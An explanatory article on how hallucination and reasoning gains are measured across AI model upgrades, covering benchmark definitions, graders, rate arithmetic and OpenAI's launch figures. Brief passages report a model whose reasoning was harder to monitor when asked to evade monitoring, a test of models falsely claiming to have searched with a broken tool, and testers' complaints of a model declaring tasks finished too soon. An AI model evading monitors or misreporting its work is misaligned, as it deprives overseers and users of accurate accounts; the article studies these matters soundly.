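# Hallucination, reasoning and interpretability across AI model upgrades: how progress is measured and what the measurements show

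## What a model upgrade is and how two versions are compared

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which their developers often replace. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Many releases are incremental upgrades, meaning new versions of an existing line of models. A new version may replace the previous one or be offered alongside it.

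Developers often give three reasons to switch to a new model. The first is that it hallucinates less, meaning that it presents fewer false or unsupported statements as fact. The second is that it reasons better, which helps it solve problems that take several steps. The third is that it is more interpretable, meaning that people can more easily work out what it does and why.

AI companies commonly advertise fewer errors and better reasoning when they launch a model. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra the most intelligent model in the world, reported a score of 98% on a very hard mathematics test, and wrote that Astra was three times less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misdescribe its own capabilities. OpenAI's November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promised better results on demanding tasks with less output text.

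Interpretability differs from the other two goals because it depends partly on who is examining the model and what method they use. Hallucination and reasoning can be measured from a model's answers by counting mistakes against an answer key. A better method for reading models' internals would make every existing model easier to interpret without changing the models themselves. Interpretability also doesn't always improve when the other two do. OpenAI praised Astra's accuracy but wrote in the same announcement that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

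### How a model is made, and what an upgrade changes

A model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer gathers a very large collection of text and splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words). For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. With natural logarithms, this loss is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01, so it is largest when the model gave the correct token a very low probability. After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text, sensible or not, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant.

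Post-training shapes how a model answers. Part of it is training on examples of good replies, which the model learns to imitate. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person, another model or an automatic check (of arithmetic, for example) scores them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer.

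A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model, covering its safety tests and some capability tests. It is usually the best public record of what changed, but its coverage is uneven. Going by the table of contents, OpenAI's Astra card has about one page on hallucinations and nearly thirty on how well observers can monitor the model's reasoning.

A user who notices that a new version makes fewer mistakes can't tell which of several possible changes is responsible. The developer may have done a new pre-training run, which gives the model a different stock of knowledge. It may have kept the old pre-trained model and redone only the post-training, which can change how readily the model answers "I don't know" even if it adds no knowledge. It may have raised the reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much chain of thought the model produces before it answers, in which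 case the weights can be the same as before. Or it may have changed the harness, the software around the model, for example by adding a search tool that lets the model look up a fact it would otherwise have guessed.

OpenAI credits Astra's improvements to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to do what people intend), but it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding product, at the same launch. Its claim that computer tasks finish 1.9 times faster applies to the new model and the new harness combined. That figure can help someone decide whether to buy the product, but it is much less useful for working out why the product improved.

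### What has to stay fixed

To compare two models without also comparing their test conditions, a tester has to hold six things fixed: the questions, the grader, the tools, the reasoning effort, the rest of the harness, and the checkpoint, which is the saved copy of the weights being tested. The Astra launch has examples of nearly every way these can affect a comparison.

Take the questions first. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI reported 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. Worried that the models might have met these old flaws in training, the company built a second version from flaws published in the previous three months. Astra got 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. (Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so memory need not account for the whole drop.)

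The source of the test questions also affects the comparison. The hallucination test in the system card uses conversations that users of OpenAI's earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on such a set are far higher than in everyday use. If an old and a new model err equally often but on different questions, a test built from the old model's mistakes will still favor the new one. OpenAI makes this point about its tests of resistance to misuse, where older models do worse partly because the attackers designed their prompts against those models. If Sol or closely related models produced the flagged conversations, some of Astra's advantage on them may also come from how the conversations were selected.

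The scoring method can change the gap between two models even when their answers stay the same. On HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians, longer answers earn more credit, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This adjustment lowers Sol's score from 64.1 to 60.5 and the older GPT-5.5's from 57.2 to 51.8, which widens Sol's lead from 6.9 points to 8.7.

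OpenAI's launch page reports each model's highest score at any reasoning effort. Comparing each model at its best is reasonable, but the two scores may come from different settings and costs, and taking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's performance slightly. The harness can matter even more. Sol scored 5.5% on the new ExploitBench with a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% with fewer limits. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments.

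Checkpoints are the hardest to track from outside because one product name can cover several of them. In OpenAI's launch tables, "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in its developer interface and work products, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In the system card, the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones first released. OpenAI also cautions that readers should generally not compare safety test scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones, since the graders, datasets and policies keep changing. Copying one number from each card therefore doesn't produce a reliable long-term trend.

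And sometimes the tester simply makes a mistake. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs.

### The Astra launch figures

The "Internal hallucination benchmark" row in OpenAI's launch table, where a lower score is better, changed after the table was published. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traces the row through archived copies of the page.

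| Copy of the page | Astra | Sol | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2.0% | 9.4% | 7.4 points | 79% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |

The absolute reduction is the old rate minus the new one, 12.2 − 4.2 = 8.0 percentage points. The relative reduction divides that by the old rate, 8.0 / 12.2, or about 66%. The revision made the absolute reduction smaller but raised the relative reduction from 66% to 79%. A headline could have changed from "a third as many hallucinations" to "about a fifth as many" even though the gap had narrowed. Relative figures behave like this whenever the rates are low, which is a good reason to ask for both.

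(What does the row count? OpenAI doesn't quite say. But 12.2 is about three times 4.2, the row sits under the heading "Alignment", and the text promises three times fewer inaccurate claims by Astra about its own capabilities. So the row probably measures false statements by the model about itself, and not errors about the world at large.)

Some of the gap between the two error rates could be luck, because a test uses only a sample of the questions that could have been asked, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. For an error rate p measured on n separate questions, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the benchmark had 1,000 items, the margin would be about 1.2 points either way at an error rate of 4.2% and about 2.0 points at 12.2%. The margin on the difference between the models would be about 2.4 points, well below the 8.0-point gap. With 100 items,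 that margin would grow to roughly 7.5 points, only slightly below the gap.

But 1,000 is an invented number, because OpenAI did not publish the real one. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and leaves out even the number of test items. They also raised the possibility of benchmaxxing, an industry term for re-running a test under different conditions to get the highest score.

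OpenAI says that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold (another word for harness) and run. It says it made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, did not find late changes strange, since the set-up is typically still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score.

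OpenAI is probably right that such shifts happen, but its explanation still seems thin. A few points of noise is a lot when the rate itself is 4.2%. The two models' rates also fell and rose together. A late checkpoint of Astra could not by itself have changed the score of Sol, which was already on sale, so a change in something both tests shared, such as the harness or the grader, seems more likely. OpenAI hasn't said which it was. The evidence of benchmaxxing is mixed. The company restored the less flattering figures within about a day, and some of its other edits raised the scores of models from its rival Anthropic. Copies of OpenAI's page also give different mathematics scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 87.8% in one and 90.2% in another, though both have 4.2% and 12.2% in the hallucination row.

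Astra was well ahead of Sol in every copy of the page, so this doesn't cast doubt on whether it improved. But it does mean that nobody outside the company can give a reliable margin of error for the size of the improvement.

### Why users' impressions can't settle it

User reports can reveal problems that tests miss, but they can have the same checkpoint problem as published scores. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops, declared tasks finished too soon and gave confusing replies, despite its impressive benchmark results. OpenAI conceded that the user experience had room to improve, but it also believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the model, which would mean they had tested an earlier checkpoint than the one released.

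A deeper problem is that users change too. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, to test whether people's verdicts on the same pair of models changed over time. It includes only pairs in which both models were fixed versions.

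For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder questions don't seem to be the main cause of the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question English prompts. A change in who was voting seems to explain only part of it. Newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, but the same voters also grew harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. Undisclosed changes to how companies ran the supposedly fixed models also seem to explain little, because their effects should have differed from model to model, and the rise was mostly shared. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for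 a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

The study tracks voters by network address, which is not quite the same as tracking people. Its data end in August 2024 and contain no text of prompts or answers. It also can't separate voters who demand more from voters who have learned to spot more flaws. Still, the effect is large. Based on ratings the researchers calculated from the site's votes, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting ties as half. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so anyone judging by that share alone would have seen no progress.

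Complaints that a model "got dumber" are sometimes correct. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work that compared two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model, released three months apart in 2023, and found large differences. But a complaint alone doesn't show whether the model changed. To find out, someone has to run the old and new versions side by side in the same period. Arena's voters were consistent at this kind of judgement through 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the share that went to the stronger model showed no trend. But even a good blind comparison only records which answer people preferred, and a voter who doesn't know the facts may well prefer the wrong one.

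## What counts as a hallucination and how its rate is calculated

To count a model's false statements, testers need a definition of what to count, a set of questions, and a person or program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. They differ on all three. They also divide the count by different totals, so two testers can accurately report hallucination rates of 40% and 88% from the same answers.

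If a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, a character's lie in a story doesn't qualify, since nobody asked for facts, and neither does a guess that the model labels as a guess. The word "unsupported" covers claims that the model had no basis for, even if they turn out to be true. (A made-up birthday will be right about once in 365 tries.)

Unlike this definition, which is based on what the model wrote, the one in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is based on where the statement came from. *HALLUHARD* counts an output as a hallucination if it has no support in the documents in the model's context or in the knowledge stored in its weights. It treats stale training data, failed document searches and bad reasoning as separate faults because each involves a different ability. *HalluLens* (2025), an earlier benchmark, uses much the same definition.

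To apply the narrower definition, a tester has to know what the model learned in training, which Fan and colleagues concede is difficult to check. The HalluLens team built tasks from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that most leading models had trained on them. But a model may have learned a claim from another source, so a mismatch with Wikipedia doesn't prove that the model invented it. Most tests instead check whether a statement is true, or whether a particular document supports it, so their hallucination counts can include several other faults.

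### Where the boundaries run

An answer is grounded if the supplied documents support it, whether or not those documents are true. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a company history that gives the firm's founding year as 1987, when the correct year is 1978. A summary that repeats 1987 is grounded but false. If the model learned the correct year in training and writes 1978 without comment, its statement is true but unsupported by the document, and a groundedness test will count it as a hallucination. The user would probably prefer a summary that gives 1987 and adds that the date looks wrong, but that answer doesn't fit neatly into either "supported" or "unsupported".

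Faulty reasoning can be impossible to tell from hallucination in a short answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. The correct answer is 30 years. A model could answer "20 years" because it recalled both birth years, 1817 and 1847, but subtracted them incorrectly, which is a reasoning error, or because it recalled a wrong birth year and subtracted correctly, which is a hallucination. A grader that compares only the final answer with the key will mark it wrong in either case. Haas and colleagues tagged only 3.7% of the test's questions as needing reasoning.

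The definitions also differ on outdated knowledge. If someone asks who a country's president is just after a new one takes office, a model whose training data ends earlier will name the old one. Fan and colleagues wouldn't call this a hallucination, because the answer used to be true and the training data supports it. By the broader definition it is one, because the model presents as current something that is now false. The same answer would be true if the model added the date its knowledge ends. Test designers mostly avoid the problem by leaving such questions out. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, limits its test of recall to facts that don't change and questions that specify a date, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?"

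A model deceives a user only if it has information that contradicts what it tells them. In one test, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model fails to acknowledge this in its final message. Suppose the message reads "Based on my search, the museum opened in 1931." If the model's chain of thought mentions the broken tool, deception is a fair description. If the model just produced the kind of sentence that usually follows such a request, this is closer to hallucination. The user sees the same words in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about the model's internals or its written reasoning. OpenAI lists this test under deception in the Astra system card, but the "Internal hallucination benchmark" in its launch table, which probably counts false claims by models about themselves, may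 cover quite similar behavior.

### From answers to rates

A tester sorts a model's answers to N questions into four piles: c correct, w wrong, p partly correct, and a abstentions, where the model declined to answer or wrote that it didn't know. Four figures follow from the piles:

- accuracy = c / N
- error share = w / N
- conditional hallucination rate = w / (w + p + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

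The conditional rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It measures how often, when a model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one instead of a partial one or none. Since w + p + a is the same as N − c, there is a simple conversion:

error share = conditional hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

This is easy to get wrong. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article about a company that tests AI models, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the company's AA-Omniscience test. The article defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That can't be right, because 54% and 88% add up to 142%. The 88% is a conditional rate. Gemini failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and 0.88 × 46% is about 40.5%, so roughly 40% of all its answers were wrong. Its net score is then 54 − 40.5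 = 13.5, which matches the published 13 to within rounding. The remaining 5.5% were partial answers or abstentions. (Artificial Analysis has also listed the model's accuracy as 56%, so none of this is exact to the last point.)

The same article reports an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which means it answered 33% of the questions wrongly and had a net score of about 10. Gemini has the better net score even though it gave more wrong answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses k points instead, Gemini scores 54 − 40.5k and Claude scores 43 − 33.1k, so Claude scores higher when k is above about 1.5. A k of 1 or less might suit a pub quiz, but most people would want a far higher value for questions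 about drug doses.

In an invented example of an upgrade, the old version gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 20, so its conditional rate is 30/50, or 60%. The new version gets ten more questions right: eight on which the old one abstained and two that it got wrong. It therefore has 60 right answers, 28 wrong answers and 12 abstentions, and its conditional rate is 28/40, or 70%. This could be reported in a headline as a ten-point rise in hallucinations, even though the new version gives fewer wrong answers and hasn't started guessing on any question that the old one declined.

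A different upgrade might not increase the number of questions the model can answer correctly. It still gets 50 right, but it now abstains on 20 of the 30 it used to get wrong. False answers fall from 30 to 10, and the conditional rate falls from 60% to 20%.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Error share | Partial or abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40.5% | 5.5% | 13.5 |
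| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33.1% | 23.9% | 9.9 |
| Invented old version | 50% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 20 |
| Upgrade that knows more | 60% | 70% | 28% | 12% | 32 |
| Upgrade that guesses less | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 40 |

A useless model can also have a low error figure. A model that declined every question would have an error share and a conditional rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues point out in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Accuracy and either error figure are enough to calculate the other measures.

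### Short factual questions

Short answers are the easiest to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI commissioned from human annotators. One annotator wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second annotator answered the question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. To make sure the questions were hard, the first annotator also looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use a question only if at least one of those answers was wrong.

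A language model grades each answer against the answer key as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is graded incorrect, no matter how much the model hedges.

Automated grading seems to work well for answers this short. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two of the grades. The answer key has more mistakes. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, 28 of the mismatches with the key came from faults in the questions or the key, such as two reputable sources giving different dates for the same event. This suggests that about 3% of the questions have such faults.

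A 3% fault rate hardly matters when models score 40%, but it matters a lot when they score close to 100%. Fan and colleagues report that a version of GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, which leaves little room to tell better models apart. Search also changes what the test measures, from recalling a fact to mostly finding and reading the right page.

Haas and colleagues at Google also found that the set contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and that almost a third of all its answers were dates. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and kinds of answer, and dropped questions with irreconcilable sources. They also removed questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and some that three leading models all answered correctly. The resulting set, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions, and testers are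 supposed to run it without search.

The team also improved the grading. To find weak spots, it ran the original grader ten times on each answer and read the answers whose marks varied most. In one, a model wrote that it couldn't find the footballer in question and that he might have played at amateur level. The old instructions didn't make clear whether to mark this as an abstention or a wrong answer. In another, the key gave 200 stars an hour as the rate at which the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify stars, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. For numerical questions, Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to the key. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct, from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. A gain of that size between two model versions would look like modest progress.

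AA-Omniscience, the source of the Gemini and Claude figures above, tests more professional knowledge, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write questions from authoritative sources and discard the vague and easy ones. The models have no search or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A separate language model sorts the answers into the four categories. For example, one question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong.

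Partly correct answers lower the conditional rate because they count in the denominator but not as wrong answers. A model that rounds its figures can therefore look more reliable than one that gives a precise figure and gets it wrong. The test also instructs models to answer only when they are sure. Few people give a chatbot that instruction, so a model that abstains often on this test may guess more in ordinary use.

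Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with AA-Omniscience v1.1, and scores from the two versions should not be compared. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. The company cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. It also changed the grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

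Removing easy questions is enough to make scores from the two versions incomparable. On 6,000 questions, a model with Gemini 3 Pro's figures would get about 3,240 right and 2,430 wrong. If 1,500 of the questions it got right were removed, its accuracy would drop from 54% to 39%, its error share would rise from 40.5% to 54%, and its net score would fall from 13.5 to −15, even though the model hadn't changed. The conditional rate would stay at 88% because it excludes correct answers, but the new questions and the new grader can change that too. Most models do score lower on the new version, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page attributes this to the dataset rather than to any decline in the models.

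### Long answers, one claim at a time

People also ask chatbots for explanations, biographies and reports, and a model that gets a fact right in a one-line answer may get it wrong in a long one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) proposes asking a model five questions separately, then all five in a single query, and checking whether the answers agree. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that score well on SimpleQA also give accurate long answers.

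Testers usually grade a long answer claim by claim. Many researchers use a system called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Fan and colleagues describe step by step. A language model first splits the answer into claims that each make sense alone. For each claim, it writes a Google query, reads the returned snippets, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. The tester can then report the share of unsupported claims. The grader needs search even if the model under test didn't have it.

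Snippets don't always show whether a claim is supported. The grader may mark a true claim as unsupported if the supporting sentence is in a table or footnote deep in a long document, and an ambiguous snippet can make a false claim look well supported. A model can also improve its hallucination rate by writing less or by making only safe, uninformative claims, so a careful tester also checks how much of the relevant information an answer contains.

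Hallucination rates are much lower when calculated per claim than per answer. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance.

A grader can start from facts already in a database instead of searching the web. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a 200-word overview of, say, the actor Robin Williams that must include his occupation, birthplace and children. Its software filters out abstentions, checks that the answer is broadly about the right person, and then looks for the three facts. It agreed with human judges 79% of the time on the broad check and 88% on the individual facts. However, a missing fact counts the same as a wrong one, so a model can lose points for leaving out Williams's children even if it made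 nothing up.

### Summaries of a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a client's own documents, runs a public leaderboard that tests groundedness. Every model must summarize the same documents using only what is in them. A classifier that Vectara trained for this purpose scores each summary's consistency with its document from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below a cut-off. The models can't search, and each summary is judged only against its document, so a faithful summary of a false document passes.

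A low rate here doesn't show that a model knows much, since it could do well by copying sentences from the document. Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure whether a model can follow an instruction to use only the text. Because each summary either passes or fails, one with a single invented detail counts the same as one with five.

The classifier's mistakes become a serious problem when hallucinations are rare. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the classifier catches 90% of bad summaries but also flags 3% of good ones. If 2% of a model's summaries are bad, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or about 4.7%. If the next version halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate will fall only to about 3.9%, and most of the flagged summaries will be false alarms.

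### Conversations with checked citations

Fan and colleagues designed the HalluHard benchmark to stay difficult even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims throughout.

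For the first three subjects, the grader takes up to five claims from each answer and looks up the source that the model cited for each. It can open full web pages and PDFs, and it keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five attempts. It then checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's designers actually required answers that don't change over time.

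The two checks give quite different results. On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search, that share was 51.6%. These models evidently find real papers more easily than they report accurately what is in them, perhaps partly because they couldn't open PDFs from the links they found.

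Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 has an average hallucination rate of 60% on HalluHard. This average covers four subjects and mixes two units. In programming, the rate is the share of answers that install, import or call something that doesn't exist. In the other three subjects, it is the share of claims that the cited source doesn't back up, and only claims with a citation are checked. A claim can still be true when its source doesn't back it up, so the 60% is not the share of the model's statements that were false.

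The grader's reliability has been checked only on a small sample, with encouraging results. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The grader matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgements. SAFE matched it on 81.8% of content judgements, a difference of only seven or eight claims. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgements, so even careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a paper supports a claim. A gap of two or three points between models on this test could easily come from the grading.

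### Conversations that users flagged

For the user-flagged conversations in its system cards, OpenAI publishes the share of answers that contain any factual error and the share that repeat the particular error the user reported. The hallucination section of its Astra card doesn't explain who or what grades the answers or whether the models could search the web, and either could greatly affect the figures.

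The first figure tends to rise with answer length because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, so a new version can improve on it just by writing shorter answers. The second is easier to check because the grader knows what to look for. But a model can avoid repeating an error by leaving the detail out or by getting it wrong in a new way.

The great advantage of this test over sets of trivia questions is that it uses questions people really asked. Apart from its bias towards older models' mistakes, its main weakness is that it depends on users noticing errors. A lawyer who looks up an invented court case may flag it, but a schoolchild probably won't flag a plausible wrong date.

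## How factual errors have changed from version to version

According to OpenAI's own tests, most of ChatGPT's recent updates have reduced its factual errors, but at least two have increased them. Some of these tests used ordinary questions, while others used questions that OpenAI picked because models tend to get them wrong. Error rates from the two kinds of test can't be compared, so the results don't form a single trend from GPT-5 to the models of late 2026.

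### Ordinary prompts, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

The earliest figures cover the "Thinking" versions of three models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI gave them thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access looked for mistakes in the answers. The news site Aigazine attributes these results to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2:

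| Model | Wrong claims, as a share of all claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If these second-hand figures are right, the first of the two upgrades made ChatGPT less accurate. GPT-5.1's share of wrong claims was more than a third higher than GPT-5's, but GPT-5.2's share was lower than both.

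Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 improved by "roughly 30 to 40 percent". Only one of the possible comparisons fits that range, the 34% drop in the share of flawed answers from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Compared with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 cut wrong claims by 27% and flawed answers by 21%. A good part of the advertised gain therefore made up for GPT-5.1 being less accurate than GPT-5.

The smaller of these gains, from 7.3% to 5.8%, could be partly chance, depending on how many prompts "thousands of prompts" means. With 2,000 answers per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points, as large as the gain itself. With 5,000, it would be about one point. If every model answered the same prompts, the true margin is probably smaller. The three-point drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is larger than the margin at either sample size.

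The two columns also suggest that errors cluster. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, answers would need to average between seven and eight claims for 5.8% of them to contain an error. ChatGPT's answers to factual questions often contain more claims than that, so either GPT-5.2's mistakes are concentrated in a few answers, or many of them are too minor to count in the second column. If the mistakes are concentrated, fewer answers would contain any than if they were spread evenly, but an answer with one mistake would be more likely than usual to contain another.

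### Hard prompts, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6

For much of 2026, ChatGPT's default models came from a separate line called Instant, which answers quickly with little or no chain of thought. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May, The Verge (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

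In August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two models: GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller one for the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and a revised GPT-5.6 Sol for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, describes the tests in more detail than the Astra card does. The tests use three sets of prompts. One represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, one contains the flagged conversations, and one contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checks the answers, and OpenAI calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one error.

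| Upgrade | High-stakes prompts | User-flagged conversations | Fact-heavy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | 52.5% fewer | 37.3% fewer | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna | over 60% fewer | roughly 30% fewer | roughly 30% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol | roughly 60% fewer | roughly 60% fewer | roughly 60% fewer |

The first row counts wrong claims. In the other two rows, OpenAI gives one round figure for both of its measures. Mynavi News' *ChatGPT、無料版を「GPT-5.6 Luna」に刷新、チャット無制限に 有料版のSolも精度向上* (2026) gives OpenAI's more exact numbers for high-stakes prompts, where the share of answers with at least one error fell by about 62% with Luna and 68% with Sol.

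Multiplying the reductions from the two comparisons gives a poor estimate of how much errors fell overall, though it is a fair guide to the direction of the change. If wrong claims on high-stakes prompts fell by 52.5% and then by another 60%, 19% of the original errors (0.475 × 0.4) would remain. This assumes that both comparisons used the same prompts and the same GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, between the two comparisons, and a set of flagged conversations changes as users flag more of them.

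Shorter answers may explain some of the new models' improvement, but most of it must have another cause. OpenAI trained Sol to be more concise, and on HealthBench, the company's set of health conversations, its average answer was 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's (1,514 characters, down from 1,922). If errors were spread evenly through the text, that would remove roughly a fifth of the flawed answers, far less than the 68% reduction. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, both new models wrote slightly longer answers than GPT-5.5 Instant. Another possible cause is better use of sources. Mynavi News reports that Sol draws more effectively on the material it consults when a question depends on dates, figures or rules, which would make ChatGPT more accurate without adding knowledge to the model.

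Luna improved nearly as much as Sol on high-stakes prompts, but only half as much on the other two sets. OpenAI may have concentrated its training on medicine, law and finance, or a smaller model may store fewer miscellaneous facts. Either way, people on the free plan got a smaller improvement on everyday factual questions than subscribers did.

These reductions don't show how often an ordinary answer is wrong, because OpenAI chose prompts on which its models are most likely to hallucinate. They are also relative, so a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

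### GPT-6 Luna gets worse

The best-known number for GPT-6 Astra, the 4.2% in OpenAI's launch table, probably measures the model's false statements about itself, so it doesn't extend any of these series. OpenAI did claim wider gains in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, where it wrote that it had trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to Astra's and that they shared its advances in factuality.

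GPT-6 Luna reached ChatGPT's free and Go plans on 7 October 2026. On 29 October, OpenAI updated it to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in an addendum to the system card that the update had higher factual error rates than the original on all six of its metrics. The rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Free users, Go subscribers and people who weren't logged in got the update. Plus and Pro subscribers would see it only after using up their messages with the main model.

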